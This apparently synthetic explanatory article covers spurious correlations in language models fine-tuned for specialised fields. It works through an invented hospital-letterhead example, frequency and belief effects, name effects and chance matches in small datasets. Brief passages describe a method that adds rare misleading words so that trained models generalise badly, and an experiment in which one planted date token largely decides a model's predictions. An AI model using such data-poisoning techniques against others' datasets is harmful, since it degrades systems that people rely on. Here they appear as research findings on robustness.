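# Spurious correlations from pretraining and fine-tuning in language models adapted to specialised domains

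## What a spurious correlation is, and how a general model is adapted to a field

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of an input and the right answer that holds in a model's training data but not where people use the model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many tools that sort or summarise text, learn many of these links along with useful ones. A hospital, law firm or bank that wants a model for its own documents usually takes a general model and trains it further on a small collection of specialised text. The model can therefore learn misleading patterns during both the long general training and the short specialised training.

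### From general text to a specialised model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn input text into a prediction. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of setting the weights. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this across a very large, general collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

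Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset chosen for a task, a field or a way of behaving. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion. It may have only been pretrained, or its developers may have already fine-tuned it, as with an off-the-shelf chat model that a clinic adapts.

The most common form of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For example, it might be given a clinical note and trained to produce the label that a doctor gave the note. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as training the model directly on those pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's judgments, then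 trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer, which suits mathematics and code.

Any of these can run on all the weights or on a few. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) estimates that full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights needs about 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than ordinary hardware offers. Most people therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two long, thin matrices, so that the adapted layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion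 weights, LoRA reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

The training stages differ enormously in size. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the full training sequence of an open model family: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, two shorter stages of continued training on selected text, then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-weight version, pretraining and continued training took about 47 days, while SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about 9. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the same recipe, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs for general fine-tuning, whereas datasets for a single medical or legal task usually contain a few thousand examples.

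### The letterhead

Every dataset is a sample from a wider population of cases, called a distribution, which has its own mix of sources, styles and answers. Researchers usually test a model on a random part of the collected data that they held back from training. This in-distribution test measures how well the model handles new cases like those it was trained on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data from a different source than the fine-tuning data, such as another hospital or decade.

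Suppose a health service wants a model that marks clinical notes as severe or not severe. It collects 1,000 notes from two hospitals, half of them severe. Northgate runs the regional trauma unit and treats the sickest patients, while Southgate sees mostly routine cases. Each hospital prints its letterhead at the top of every note. The first row below describes the training notes. The second describes 1,000 notes from a hospital group that uses the same two letterheads, but where severity is unrelated to the letterhead.

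| Notes | Northgate, severe | Northgate, not severe | Southgate, severe | Southgate, not severe | Score from letterhead alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| New hospital group | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

A model that uses only the letterhead, answering "severe" for Northgate and "not severe" for Southgate, gets 900 of the 1,000 training notes right. It will also score about 90% on fresh notes from the same two hospitals, so the in-distribution test doesn't reveal the problem. At the new group it does no better than chance. If a second model used the symptoms and got 85% right everywhere, anyone choosing between the two by the in-distribution test would pick the letterhead model, even though it is much less accurate at the new group.

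The target feature is the property of the input that determines the right answer, which here is the patient's condition as the note describes it. The link between letterhead and severity is the spurious correlation, and it becomes a shortcut once a model has learned to rely on it. Whether a model uses a correlation in its data depends partly on extractability, which is how easily the feature can be read from the model's internal representation. The 100 notes in which the letterhead points to the wrong severity are counterexamples. The letterhead-only model gets all of them wrong and the other 900 right, which gives it 90% accuracy overall. Fifty of its errors are severely ill patients whom it marks as routine.

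A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them vary together though neither causes the other. Here the confounder is the hospital. Northgate's role in the region brings it sicker patients, and Northgate also prints the letterhead, but changing the letterhead would not make patients any healthier. Some machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, advises against this.

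The survey also defines spurious correlations formally. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and only a subset of those features, F_relevant, bears on the task as people intend it. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside F_relevant is spurious, however strong. But if the letterhead had matched the label in all 1,000 notes, a model could not have learned from the data which of the two features its makers meant. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by sampling. The correlation due to Northgate's trauma unit exists in the world. If the health service had instead taken emergency notes from one hospital and check-up notes from the other, the sampling would have created the same 90% correlation.

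"Spurious" has a different meaning in statistics, where it describes any correlation that is not causal, whether it arises by chance or from a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that such a correlation can still be useful. The moon drives both the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, so one predicts the other quite well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 defined spuriousness causally. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it does not generalise to new data. This is the sense that matters when a model is about to move from one hospital to another, and whether a correlation is spurious in this sense always depends on which new data is meant.

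Real datasets contain cues similar to the letterhead. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image models on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained model reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of images from the two. The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers resampled the data so that only the pneumonia rates differed. When the rates were equal, the model performed about as well at the outside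 hospital as it did on the original two systems. When they differed tenfold, it performed better on the original two but not at the outside hospital.

In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied notes on drug abuse from two institutions. Annotators had marked 41.1% of the notes from one institution positive and 19.8% from the other, probably because the two sets were put together differently. When the team varied the balance of positive cases between the sites at test time, an ordinary classifier that looked at which words were present scored between about 0.95 and 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This is a much smaller fall than from 90% to 50%. A working classifier usually relies on both the target feature and the shortcut, and the damage depends on how much it relies on each.

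### Where the idea comes from

Most past research on spurious correlations studied small models. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it uses the same words. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule that a sentence follows if all the words match, and 261 contradicted it. The researchers wrote test sentences that break this rule and tested four models on them, including BERT, then a leading pretrained model. All four scored well on the ordinary test, but most of their accuracies on the new sentences were under 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

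Later pretrained models did better on this test, but Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that the gain depended on a few counterexamples in the training set. They counted 727 among its 393,000 sentence pairs. As they removed these and similar pairs, most of the pretrained models fell back to near-chance accuracy.

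The term "shortcut learning" spread with *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. It brought together failures that different fields had treated separately, including image models that recognise cows by the grass and a game-playing program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. The problem persists in large models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found large language models relying on links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, though it did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

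### What sets specialised fields apart

Labels in medicine or law have to come from experts, whose time is expensive. *EvoPool* (2026) puts the usual cost of a specialised dataset at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) needed dozens of legal experts to produce some 13,000 contract annotations. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* treats fewer than 5,000 training examples as realistic and more than 30,000 as out of reach for a single hospital system. Some datasets are far smaller. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations*, a systematic review, lists psychotherapy datasets of 146, 300 and 593 samples, alongside a diabetes dataset of more than 370,000 records. In the smallest datasets, features can correlate with labels by chance.

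The examples also come from few places. Much research on clinical text uses MIMIC-III, and *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* cautions that its notes all come from one institution in one country. MIMIC-CXR, a related collection of X-rays and reports, also comes from a single centre, and *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* compares its role in the field to that of ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train a generation of image models. Local habits of phrasing, formatting and referral then appear throughout both the training and test sets.

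Both conditions make counterexamples scarce. At the rate Tu and colleagues counted, a dataset of 5,000 examples would contain about nine counterexamples. A single-hospital dataset may have none for some patterns, because the cases that would contradict them are in another hospital's records.

Scores often fall when a specialised model is used on data from a new source. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), classifiers fine-tuned on obstetrics and gynaecology notes scored between 0.91 and 0.97 on further notes from that set, and between 0.59 and 0.71 on notes from another hospital. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because the other hospital's notes may contain words that were not in the training data or express the same attitudes differently.

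### Ignorance and social bias

A model can also be wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) covers such errors, whether the model failed to learn new facts or fine-tuning damaged old ones, and gives an invented statute and a wrong drug dose as examples of the harm. One way to distinguish these errors from shortcut errors is to change only the suspect feature. If the model's label for a note changes from "not severe" to "severe" when someone swaps the letterhead, the model is using a shortcut. If the label is wrong under either letterhead, missing knowledge is the more likely cause. Missing knowledge can also lead to shortcut use, since a model that cannot interpret a raised lactate level has little besides the letterhead to go on.

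Social bias and spurious correlation overlap, but either can occur without the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men and could infer an applicant's sex from the name of a women's college, but they add that only some problems of unfairness come from shortcuts. An insurer's model that charges more in poor districts might predict claims accurately wherever the insurer uses it and still be unjust. The letterhead refers to no social group, but relying on it would also be a social bias if Southgate serves the poorer side of town, because the severely ill patients the model misses are Southgate's.

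### Two sources

A pretraining bias is a spurious correlation that the model already has before fine-tuning, and a fine-tuning bias is one it learns from the fine-tuning data. The letterhead, as described so far, is a fine-tuning bias, and anyone with the 1,000 notes could find it by counting. Pretraining biases are harder to see because the pretraining text is vast and often unavailable to the people doing the fine-tuning, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) models them as an unobserved confounder. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) found an association between alcohol and drug use in models reading clinical notes, which is probably a pretraining bias.

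Pretraining and fine-tuning can both affect how a model uses the same feature. Suppose Northgate is famous, and the pretraining text mentions it mostly in stories about grave illness. The base model then associates the name with "severe" before fine-tuning, and the training notes add their 90% match. Fine-tuning might strengthen the existing association or leave it unchanged. With a different set of notes, in which Northgate sent the routine cases, fine-tuning might reverse the association, or only hide it until the model was used at a hospital unlike the first two. The question is which of these happens, and under what conditions.

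## How pretraining gives a model misleading associations

Pretraining rewards a language model for learning any regularity that helps it predict the next token, whether or not that regularity is relevant to the tasks people later give the model. A base model that links Northgate with grave illness has learned one such regularity.

### What next-word prediction rewards

Training lowers the model's average loss over a collection of texts. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When a context can have several continuations, the average loss is lowest if the model gives each one a probability equal to its frequency after that context. The model can therefore lower its loss by using any feature of the context that shifts those frequencies.

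Suppose sentences about a hospital patient end in either "critical" or "stable". Overall, 20% end in "critical", but 60% of those that mention a hospital called Northgate do. On the Northgate sentences, a model that ignores the name and gives "critical" a probability of 20% has an average loss of 1.05, using natural logarithms. A model that uses the name and gives "critical" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, so training moves the weights towards using the name. Because the loss depends only on which word came next, training would do the same whether Northgate made people ill, took in the sickest patients or just had a press office that publicised its sickest patients.

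A model learns to use events and phrasings as predictors in the same way. Earthquake reports go on to mention rescue teams, school word problems nearly always have an answer, and "therefore" usually introduces something the writer believes.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) drew predictions from this about tasks that have a single right answer, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. Probability doesn't affect the right answer in these tasks, but the paper predicted that a model's accuracy would still depend on how probable the answer is as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, on how probable the input is. It compares such quirks to human back pain, which comes from using the body in ways it did not adapt for.

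Word frequencies learned in pretraining can lead a model to choose a probable answer over the correct one. Suppose a model is decoding a cipher, and its working favours a rare word over a common one by 20 to 1. If the common word is 100 times as frequent in ordinary text, together these favour the common word by 5 to 1. Choosing the common word would be right more often over many ordinary messages, but wrong whenever the message contains the rare word. Next-word training pushes a neural network's outputs towards this result, though the network doesn't do the calculation explicitly.

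### What more text and larger models change

More text weakens links that arose by chance. If a small hospital appears in five documents and four of them report deaths, the association is probably an accident of sampling, and after 5,000 mentions the proportion will settle near its true value. But the link between Northgate and "critical" holds throughout the text, so more text of the same kind would only strengthen it. Text about Northgate's routine patients could weaken the link, if such text exists.

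Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, varied model size and pretraining text separately. They pretrained four sizes of BERT, from 11 million to 110 million weights, on Wikipedia, on a large scrape of the web, or on both. Larger models trained on the web text completed sentences about religious, sexual and other groups more negatively, while larger models trained on Wikipedia tied occupations more strongly to one gender. The team found matching patterns in the texts. The web scrape was more negative about those groups, and Wikipedia's articles on occupations used more male pronouns. These models are tiny by today's standards, but the result is consistent with models learning such associations from their pretraining text, since a larger model fits that text more closely, including its unwanted patterns.

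Yet size can also make a shortcut less necessary. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which the largest BERT scored 23 percentage points higher than the smallest on McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's word-overlap test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size, and that popular knowledge tends to suppress less popular knowledge. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) found that models could produce 27.3% of a pool of facts at 8 billion weights, 36.9% at 70 billion and 39.0% at 405 billion. A larger model is more likely to have learned something specific about an obscure hospital, so it has less need for a stereotype, but the gains shrink as size increases.

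A model's size alone is a poor guide to how strongly its pretraining overrides the prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes, and four of these used prompts that conflicted with memorised text. One redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value. Another asked for a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models more often gave the familiar version. On several of the winning tasks, though, the trend reversed in still larger models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) later found that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, readily followed prompts that contradicted its stored knowledge.

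### Frequency effects

A model shows a frequency effect when its accuracy varies with how often a word, number or task occurs in its pretraining text. Razeghi and colleagues showed this for arithmetic in 2022. According to the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), they found that a model's accuracy on numerical questions correlated strongly with how often the terms in them had appeared in its pretraining data. The rules of multiplication are the same for 24 and 23, so a model that had learned only the rules would not show this pattern. The manual also notes that tokenisation complicates the picture, because accuracy depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens, and the split can differ between common and rare numbers.

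In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show ...* (October 2024), the most direct test on a reasoning model, McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview four tasks, each with a single right answer: decoding a shift cipher (in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet), decoding Pig Latin, swapping certain words with their neighbours, and reversing a list. In each task they varied how probable the correct answer was as text. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It often did better than the five older models tested, but like them it was more accurate when the answer was more probable.

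The frequency of the task itself mattered less. Online text contains many ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places and few that shift by 12, and the older models were far better at the common kind. In the basic tests, o1-preview did about equally well on both. The researchers suspected that these tests were too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. Its hidden reasoning was also longer on some rare tasks. It formed acronyms from second letters almost as accurately as from first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens.

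So the effect had shrunk by late 2024 but had not vanished. No one appears to have repeated these tests on a reasoning model from 2026. The nearest recent work, *FreqBLiMP* (2026), tests grammar with pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, replacing common words with rare ones while keeping the grammatical contrast. Judgements that depend on knowing the particular word got worse, while those with a visible cue, such as a word ending, held up fairly well. Rarity is hard to isolate here too, because rare words break into more tokens and appear in less typical contexts. Still, the difference makes sense, because a model can learn a rule with a visible cue from common words and apply it to rare ones, but it can learn what is peculiar to a word only from text that contains that word.

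### Belief effects

A belief effect occurs when a model accepts an inference because its conclusion is true or familiar, rather than because the conclusion follows from the premises. An example is the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't establish it, since grass also needs water and isn't a flower. A model trained on ordinary text gives "roses are flowers" a high probability with or without the premises, and that can lead it to judge the argument valid. People make the same mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews earlier work on the effect in people and language models, including a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues that found it in language models on two classic tests of human reasoning.

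Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each by replacing meaningful words with invented ones such as "blargs", reversing the premises, or both. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and plausibility agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. This gap averaged 10.8 points across the models. It was almost zero for the strongest models and around 30 points or more for others.

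Part of this gap comes from the mix of arguments in each group rather than from belief. The team counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so the two groups contain very different proportions of valid and invalid arguments. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agree" items are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 "conflict" items. A model that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, and would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. To allow for this, the last column below gives the gap that each model would show if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual overall rates but ignored plausibility.

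| Model | Overall accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Measured gap (points) | Gap without any belief effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.0% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 98.6% | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | +7.9 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 42.8% | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 69.8% | 46.7% | +31.6 | +23.1 |
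| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | −13.7 | −24.7 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, tends to reject arguments, which explains the whole gap that made it look heavily biased in the original analysis. Gemma accepts nearly all the valid arguments but also more than half of the invalid ones, which makes it appear to have the reverse of a belief bias. Compared with its own baseline, it favours plausible conclusions by about 11 points, slightly more than Llama does. The correction doesn't change the result for the strongest models, because they make too few errors of any kind for the mixture to matter. GPT-OSS-20B, also a reasoning model, is less than a third the size of Llama 3.3 70B, so size can't explain the difference between them.

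On simple syllogisms, the belief effect has nearly vanished from the best models of 2025. It may be larger on harder arguments. Task frequency affected o1-preview only when the tasks became difficult, and accuracy of 99% suggests that these syllogisms may also be too easy to show an effect. Small models still have the problem. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating content from logic, reports a strong effect in Qwen 3 4B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. The paper also warns that, with so few test items, the competition's main score is sensitive enough to heavily penalise an accurate system with hardly any bias.

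### Name effects

If a model solves a problem about Sophie's 12 apples but fails the same problem about Omar's 17 pears, something other than the arithmetic is affecting its answer. The best-known test of this is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems. It tested 25 models on 50 versions of each problem, with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell on the new versions, slightly when only the names changed, more when the numbers changed, and most when both did. Researchers have since run similar tests by swapping drug names and company names.

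The paper also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, which cut accuracy by up to 65%. It attributes this drop to an association from pretraining, where models learned from problems in which every piece of information was needed.

The original conclusion that models lack genuine reasoning has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the 25 models, all open and under 30 billion weights. A hard question tends to be hard in every version, so 50 versions of it are not 50 independent tests. After accounting for this, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the effect in four of the eight. For two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they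 could find was patterns learned from the training data.

Average scores can hide inconsistent performance on the same problem. *VAR-MATH* (2025) rewrote competition problems with several sets of numbers and scored models both on average and by whether they solved every version. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B got 10.8% on the original problems of one 2024 competition and 7.9% on average over the new versions, but only 3.2% when it had to solve them all. The first drop suggests that the model had memorised some published problems. The second shows that it often solved one version of a problem and failed another. A 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning held up much better, losing 4.6% on the 2025 competition when scored on average over the new versions.

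Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, filled templates from school mathematics, finance and engineering by searching for the names and numbers that most reduced each model's accuracy. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much as it did with random names and numbers. This matters to anyone who needs a guarantee for every case, but it is of little use for judging the average case. It's also weak evidence about the effect of names, because the search could pick harder numbers too. The models were from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, none of them current.

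Names alone now seem to have very little effect on stronger models. *INDUCTION* (2026) includes a trial that replaced all the symbols in 30 logic problems with invented words. Gemini 3's correct answers fell from 12 to 10, while GPT-5.2's rose from 20 to 22. With so few problems, these changes could easily be due to chance.

A much larger test suggests that models now have more trouble with changes to a problem's mathematical setting than with changes to its variable names. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) tested 18 models on altered versions of 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. Some versions only renamed the variables, using descriptive names, unrelated nouns, misleading terms or random letters. Others changed the mathematical setting but kept the plan of the proof. Renaming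 lowered scores slightly, and helpful names had almost no effect. Changing the setting lowered scores far more, and the gap stayed large even for the strongest models.

It is uncertain how much of that larger drop comes from relying on familiar problems. In the paper's example, the answer changes from a simple expression with a square root to the root of a cubic equation, so the new version may just be harder. Another experiment offers some evidence that the two changes cause different kinds of failure. When the researchers supplied the opening of an expert's solution, models solved many of the problems they had failed after renaming, but few of those they had failed after a change of setting.

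Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in other ways. The stronger of the four models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled rewording and format changes well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also ignored irrelevant sentences, which had badly hurt older models' performance. But all four did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that none exists. Even the models that handle rewording well seem to still associate word problems with having an answer, although the study did not test that explanation.

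### When the association is right

The associations that cause these errors come from the same training, and often the same sentences, as the knowledge that makes a pretrained model worth adapting. A model that has been trained on a wide range of text already connects a raised lactate level with sepsis, and "without prejudice" with settlement letters. A few thousand labelled notes are enough to build a useful classifier largely because the model already has this knowledge. The training loss falls whenever an association improves prediction, whether it involves lactate or the Northgate letterhead.

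The same association can also help in one use and cause errors in another. One of the winning tasks in the inverse-scaling contest asked models to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling, and larger models tended to correct it. That correction would be useful in proofreading but wrong in a court transcript. Similarly, assuming that a cough is a passing infection is usually right in a general practice but dangerous in a clinic for rare lung disease, whose patients are there because the usual explanation failed.

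The disagreement is therefore mostly about which cases a model will be used on. If those cases resemble the text it was trained on, removing its associations would make it less accurate. Specialised users have more reason to worry, because many of them collect the cases that general text leaves out.

### Reasoning before answering

In the cipher example, the model's working favoured the rare word by only 20 to 1, too little to overcome the common word's advantage of 100 to 1. If a reasoning model decodes one letter at a time and writes each letter down, its working might favour the rare word by 10,000 to 1, enough to outweigh the common word's unchanged advantage. Writing out the steps also breaks an unusual task into ordinary ones, since even someone who has never seen a 12-place cipher can count back 12 letters. Where a rule can check the answer, reinforcement learning also discourages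 plausible wrong answers, because they receive no reward.

Reasoning in steps may not remove the effect, because the model produces each step by the same kind of prediction and can write a step that is probable but wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest this as one source of the errors they saw in o1-preview. They also suggest that a model choosing between several lines of reasoning may favour the one that ends in a more plausible answer.

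*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to reason step by step about syllogisms often wrote an orderly argument and then reached the verdict that plausibility favoured, in one case on the grounds that birds obviously aren't cows. Poddar and colleagues found that a similar instruction made no clear difference, but their prompt also required a one-word reply, which left little room for written reasoning. Both results come from prompting models to reason, and training a model to reason may achieve more.

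A model's prior beliefs can also affect how much it reasons. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measured how strongly models favoured an answer before they wrote anything. When models had a strong initial preference, they wrote shorter reasoning and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. The paper also reports that these beliefs matter more in questions that depend on recalled knowledge than in mathematics. Most questions in medicine and law depend on recalled knowledge, but most of the evidence that reasoning models no longer show these effects comes from mathematics and logic puzzles.

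## How fine-tuning on a small dataset adds new shortcuts

In a small fine-tuning dataset, a word can correlate with the labels by chance. The people who collect the examples can also unintentionally tie the task to a particular source, format or tone. The model then learns these correlations along with the useful ones.

### Chance matches

Suppose someone labels 100 notes "severe" or "not severe" by flipping a fair coin for each, so the labels have nothing to do with the text. If a word appears in 10 of the notes, the probability that all 10 have the same label is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002. But if 5,000 words each appear in 10 notes, about 10 of those words will appear only in notes with one label. About 100 more will have the same label in nine of their 10 notes. A hundred long discharge summaries could easily contain 5,000 such features, since phrases, abbreviations and quirks of layout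 count as well as single words.

Roughly two-thirds of the notes would contain at least one of the 10 perfect words. A model that used those words and guessed on the rest would get about 83% of the training labels right, even though there is nothing to learn. On new notes it would get 50%. An in-distribution test can therefore expose a chance match, though not the letterhead shortcut, if the test is large enough. With 20 test notes, a model that is only guessing still scores 65% or more about 13% of the time.

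More data removes chance matches between common words and labels, but a larger dataset also contains more words that appear only 10 times. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that most words appearing in at least 50 examples of two public datasets revealed little about the label. But their cut-off excluded rarer words, which are the most likely to match a label by chance.

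*Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) gives the name "Nolan" as an example of a misleading word. Unlike "good" or "boring", it has no bearing on the right label, but a model can still rely on it. The paper's method finds words that are rare and occur mostly with one label, because these affect a model strongly, and adds them to a dataset so that models trained on that data generalise badly.

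Real labels depend on the text, so a model can learn features that predict them reliably, and many features that match the labels only by chance never become shortcuts. The risk of shortcuts is greatest when the dataset is tiny and the target feature is hard to learn, as might be the case with a set of 146 psychotherapy transcripts.

### How people collect the examples

Many ordinary decisions about data can link a label to the source of the data, as choosing two hospitals linked severity to the letterhead. If a bank takes its fraud cases from investigators' reports and its normal cases from web forms, leftover web markup will predict that a case is normal. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, notes that datasets gathered from the web often contain such markup and inconsistent formatting.

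Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat the curator's choices as a confounder, because they determine both the task the examples teach and how they teach it. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned a model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The model's answers on unrelated political topics then moved to the right, although the data was meant to teach it about money.

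This kind of link can be harder to find than the letterhead, which simple counting would reveal. If every answer in a dataset has the same slant, the dataset has no contrasting answers, so the slant shows up only in a comparison with other text.

### What the training step learns

At each step, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A very small model shows why this procedure doesn't separate useful features from misleading ones.

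The model in this example scores each note as a × letterhead + b × symptoms. The letterhead is +1 for Northgate and −1 for Southgate, and the symptoms are +1 if they suggest a severe case and −1 if they don't. The weights a and b start at zero. With the usual loss for a two-way choice, the first step raises each weight in proportion to how often its feature agrees with the label minus how often it disagrees. The letterhead agrees in 90% of the training notes, so its difference is 0.8. If the symptoms agree in 85%, their difference is 0.7, and the letterhead's weight grows faster at first. As in pretraining, the update doesn't depend on why either feature agrees with the label. In later steps the counterexamples matter more because the model still gets them wrong.

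A language model learning to write answers can pick up many more features, including tone and layout, because the loss covers every token of the example answer. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split each example's gradient into a part that teaches the task and a part that teaches an incidental property. If that property is the same throughout the data, its part of the gradient points in the same direction for every example, so the effect accumulates. Suppose each of 1,000 examples pushes the weights by 1 unit in a shared direction and by 3 units in a direction of its own. The shared pushes total 1,000 units, while the others partly cancel and total about 95.

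The task also has a shared component, but a complex task spreads it over many directions. For example, financial advice covers many topics, such as pensions and mortgages, but a political slant can be the same across all of them.

The paper also argues that an unexpected property produces a larger gradient. If a model assigns the next token a probability of p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 for a token assigned 90% probability and 0.99 for one assigned 1%. An unusual tone would therefore have a large effect early in training, until the model learned to predict it.

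This account assumes a clean split between the task and the incidental property, and its mathematical results require the incidental part to be much larger than the task part. That may be true of a dataset in which every answer has an odd tone, but it is less plausible for a faint habit of phrasing or an association that the base model already has.

### Planting a single token

Mateos Salles and colleagues tested how easily a model learns a meaningless cue. They added dates, country names or web markup to training examples of one class, then fine-tuned models with LoRA on four classification tasks, including film reviews and financial text. Most of the models had between 22 million and 8 billion weights.

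In one test, a single token, a date, largely determined a model's predictions. Researchers added the date to every training example of one class, and then to all 25,000 test examples, whatever their class. A model trained without added dates put 14,003 of the test examples in the first class and 10,997 in the second. A model trained with the date in first-class examples put 24,686 in the first class, and one trained with it in second-class examples put 24,488 in the second.

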